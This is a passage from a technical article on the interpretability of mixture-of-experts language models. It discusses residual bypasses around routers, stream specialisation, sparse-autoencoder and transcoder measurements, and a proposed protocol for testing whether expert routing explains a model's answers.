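Adding coordinate values can have a larger effect than removing them. The researchers took seven coordinate values from the same prompt and added them, at 1.5 times their normal strength, to "A rectangle has four". The top prediction changed from "sides" to "degrees", and none of 500 random sets produced that change. Because the researchers chose the prompts and the strength after looking at results, the experiment shows that these coordinates can change a prediction, but not how often the model depends on them.

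MoWE leaves the main bypasses in place. Attention can still write to every coordinate, and each coordinate accumulates what every earlier layer wrote there. The selected experts also read the whole vector, so the record doesn't show which content they used. The design makes the experts' outputs easier to locate, but the experiments don't show that the model depends less on what passes around its routers.

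### Giving each stream its own objective

Models with several residual streams could restrict the bypass itself if each stream carried only one kind of information. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) tried to encourage this separation in search models, which are not MoE models. They added two or four streams to ModernBERT, a pretrained text encoder, and trained it to match queries to documents both by shared words and by meaning.

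In the specialised version, half of the streams after the last layer supplied the word-matching score and the other half supplied the meaning-matching score. In the control, both scores used the average of all streams. Specialisation raised the average score on 13 search benchmarks from 0.431 to 0.449 (out of 1) with two streams and from 0.441 to 0.453 with four. Specialisation also improved a larger encoder. The specialised models did worse on four of the benchmarks.

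The streams separated only in the last layers, where cosine similarity fell to about 0.3 between streams with different objectives but stayed at about 0.99 between streams with the same objective. The streams also mixed less. With two streams, each kept nearly all of its own content when passing around a layer, compared with about 73% in the control.

Information still moved between the groups through the layers. The last feed-forward networks shifted towards reading from the word-matching streams and writing to the meaning-matching ones. Agarwal and colleagues then removed the mixing and retrained the four-stream models. The specialised version still scored higher than the control, at 0.455 compared with 0.442. The models could therefore learn to do without mixing, but the original models may still have used it.

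Even without mixing, this design can't isolate the streams, because every layer reads a weighted sum of all streams and writes its output back to all of them. The weights come from sigmoids, so they can approach zero but never reach it.

The streams may also contain much the same information. Linear CKA, a second similarity measure that ignores rotations and constant offsets between two sets of vectors, stayed close to 1 throughout the network. Replacing one group's streams with those from another input would show directly whether the other group's score depends on them.

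### Fitting the gate to a finished network

A developer can also freeze the rest of the network before training a gate, as in some of Aquino-Michaels' experiments, so that the network can't adapt to the gate.

But freezing also preserves the bypasses and the finished model's dependence on them. The network has never learned to work with parts switched off, so a gate that blocks much of the computation will probably harm it. If the developer later trains the whole model to repair that harm, the network can start adapting to the gate again.

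### Making the bypass readable

If a bypass has to stay, researchers can try to describe what it carries. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, which RouterInterp also uses to rewrite vectors in terms of a few learned features. A transcoder instead uses such features to predict a layer's output from its input. The usual measure of what they miss is

unexplained variance = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

where x is the original vector, x̂ the reconstruction, x̄ the average vector and E an average over tokens.

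Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides autoencoders for the residual stream at every layer of two MoE models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Each autoencoder has up to 128,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active for each token. The description of their training gives no figure for the variance they leave unexplained.

Results for dense models give some idea of what is possible. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), replacing the residual stream at one layer of Qwen3-8B with its reconstruction scored about 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the predictions don't change. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders for Qwen3-4B reproduced the residual stream well but did notably worse on the outputs of middle-layer feed-forward networks.

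Low unexplained variance can be misleading if the vectors vary mostly along one direction. If that direction accounts for 90% of the variance, an autoencoder that reproduces it perfectly but captures only half of the remaining variance leaves just 5% unexplained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore also measures the error outside the dominant direction.

Unexplained variance also doesn't measure the effect on predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a few of the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B, with a small trained correction, preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did but reproduced the layer's output less accurately.

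They also trained a transcoder on one MoE layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Only 25.6% of the layer's neurons had a closely matching feature, or 44.0% when training started from the neurons' own weights. The other neurons may still be explained, because several features can together represent one neuron. These percentages are also weak evidence about the bypass, since the shared expert has only 512 of the layer's 131,584 neurons.

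The gated path is also hard to describe. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, gave every routed expert in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own small dictionary of features, which was used only when the router selected that expert. The autoencoder version left 48% of the variance in the experts' outputs unexplained, and the transcoder version 57%. Training used only 10 million tokens, so longer training might reduce these figures. The dictionaries did not cover the shared expert.

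None of these studies trained a dictionary on a shared expert's output alone, so it is still unknown how much of that bypass people could interpret. Like the unnamed remainder in Steerling-8B, whatever a dictionary misses can affect the answer without appearing in the description.

### How to test a readable gate

The protocol below combines methods from the studies discussed so far and is not an established standard. A developer might say that a gate sends legal text to certain experts and that this explains how the model answers legal questions. A researcher should first check whether the label "legal text" predicts the gate's choices on new text better than labels borrowed from other experts do. Four tests can then show whether the answers depend on those choices.

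In a random-gate control, the researcher gives each legal token the experts that the gate chose for some other token, keeping the number of experts and the gate weights the same. The researcher should report the average absolute change in loss. A large change means that the answers depend on which experts run. If the change is small, the researcher should remove the routed experts' output. Serious harm from this removal would suggest that the experts are interchangeable. If there is little harm, that would suggest that other parts of the network produce the answers or compensate for the missing output.

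A random control must remove only the match between tokens and experts. When Bistras and Johnson reassigned their dictionaries at random for each text, the transcoder's explained variance fell from 43% to 12%, partly because a dictionary no longer had any information about which expert's output it should predict.

Tests of particular experts should compare sets of equal size. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) made this comparison in Mixtral. Patching in the outputs of the two experts chosen on the original prompt had a larger effect than patching in those of other pairs. The paper treats this result as a check on its reconstruction of the block's output, not as evidence that those two experts are special.

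In a **bypass ablation** of a shared expert, the researcher replaces the expert's output with its average and also reduces the output in steps. Deleting the skip connection would destroy most of the token's information, so the researcher replaces its vector with the one from a similar prompt and keeps the gate's original choices and weights. The table shows how to interpret this test together with the random-gate control.

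| Effect of a random gate | Effect of changing the bypass | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | The answers depend on the gate's choices and little on this bypass |
| Small | Large | The answers depend on the bypass, so the routing record explains little |
| Large | Large | The answers depend on both, and their shares may not add up |
| Small | Small | Each path may make up for the other, so the researcher should change both together |

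The researcher patches the gate's choices from a non-legal prompt into a legal one in two runs, one that lets later routers change their choices in response and one that holds them to their original experts, as Xu and colleagues did. If the effect disappears when later routing is fixed, the gate works mainly by changing which experts run later. If the effect remains, the gate affects the answer even without those changes. The researcher should compare the two runs for each prompt, not just on average.

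The researcher trains the whole model further, then rechecks the label and repeats the other tests. If the label has become less accurate, the gate's meaning has drifted. If the label still holds but random routing does less harm than before, the network may have changed so that the choice of experts matters less, or a bypass may now do some of the computation that the routed experts did. Removing the routed experts' output again would help separate these explanations. If neither the label nor the effects have changed, the gate's role has survived that amount and kind of training, but a developer who later fine-tunes the model on different data would need to test it again.
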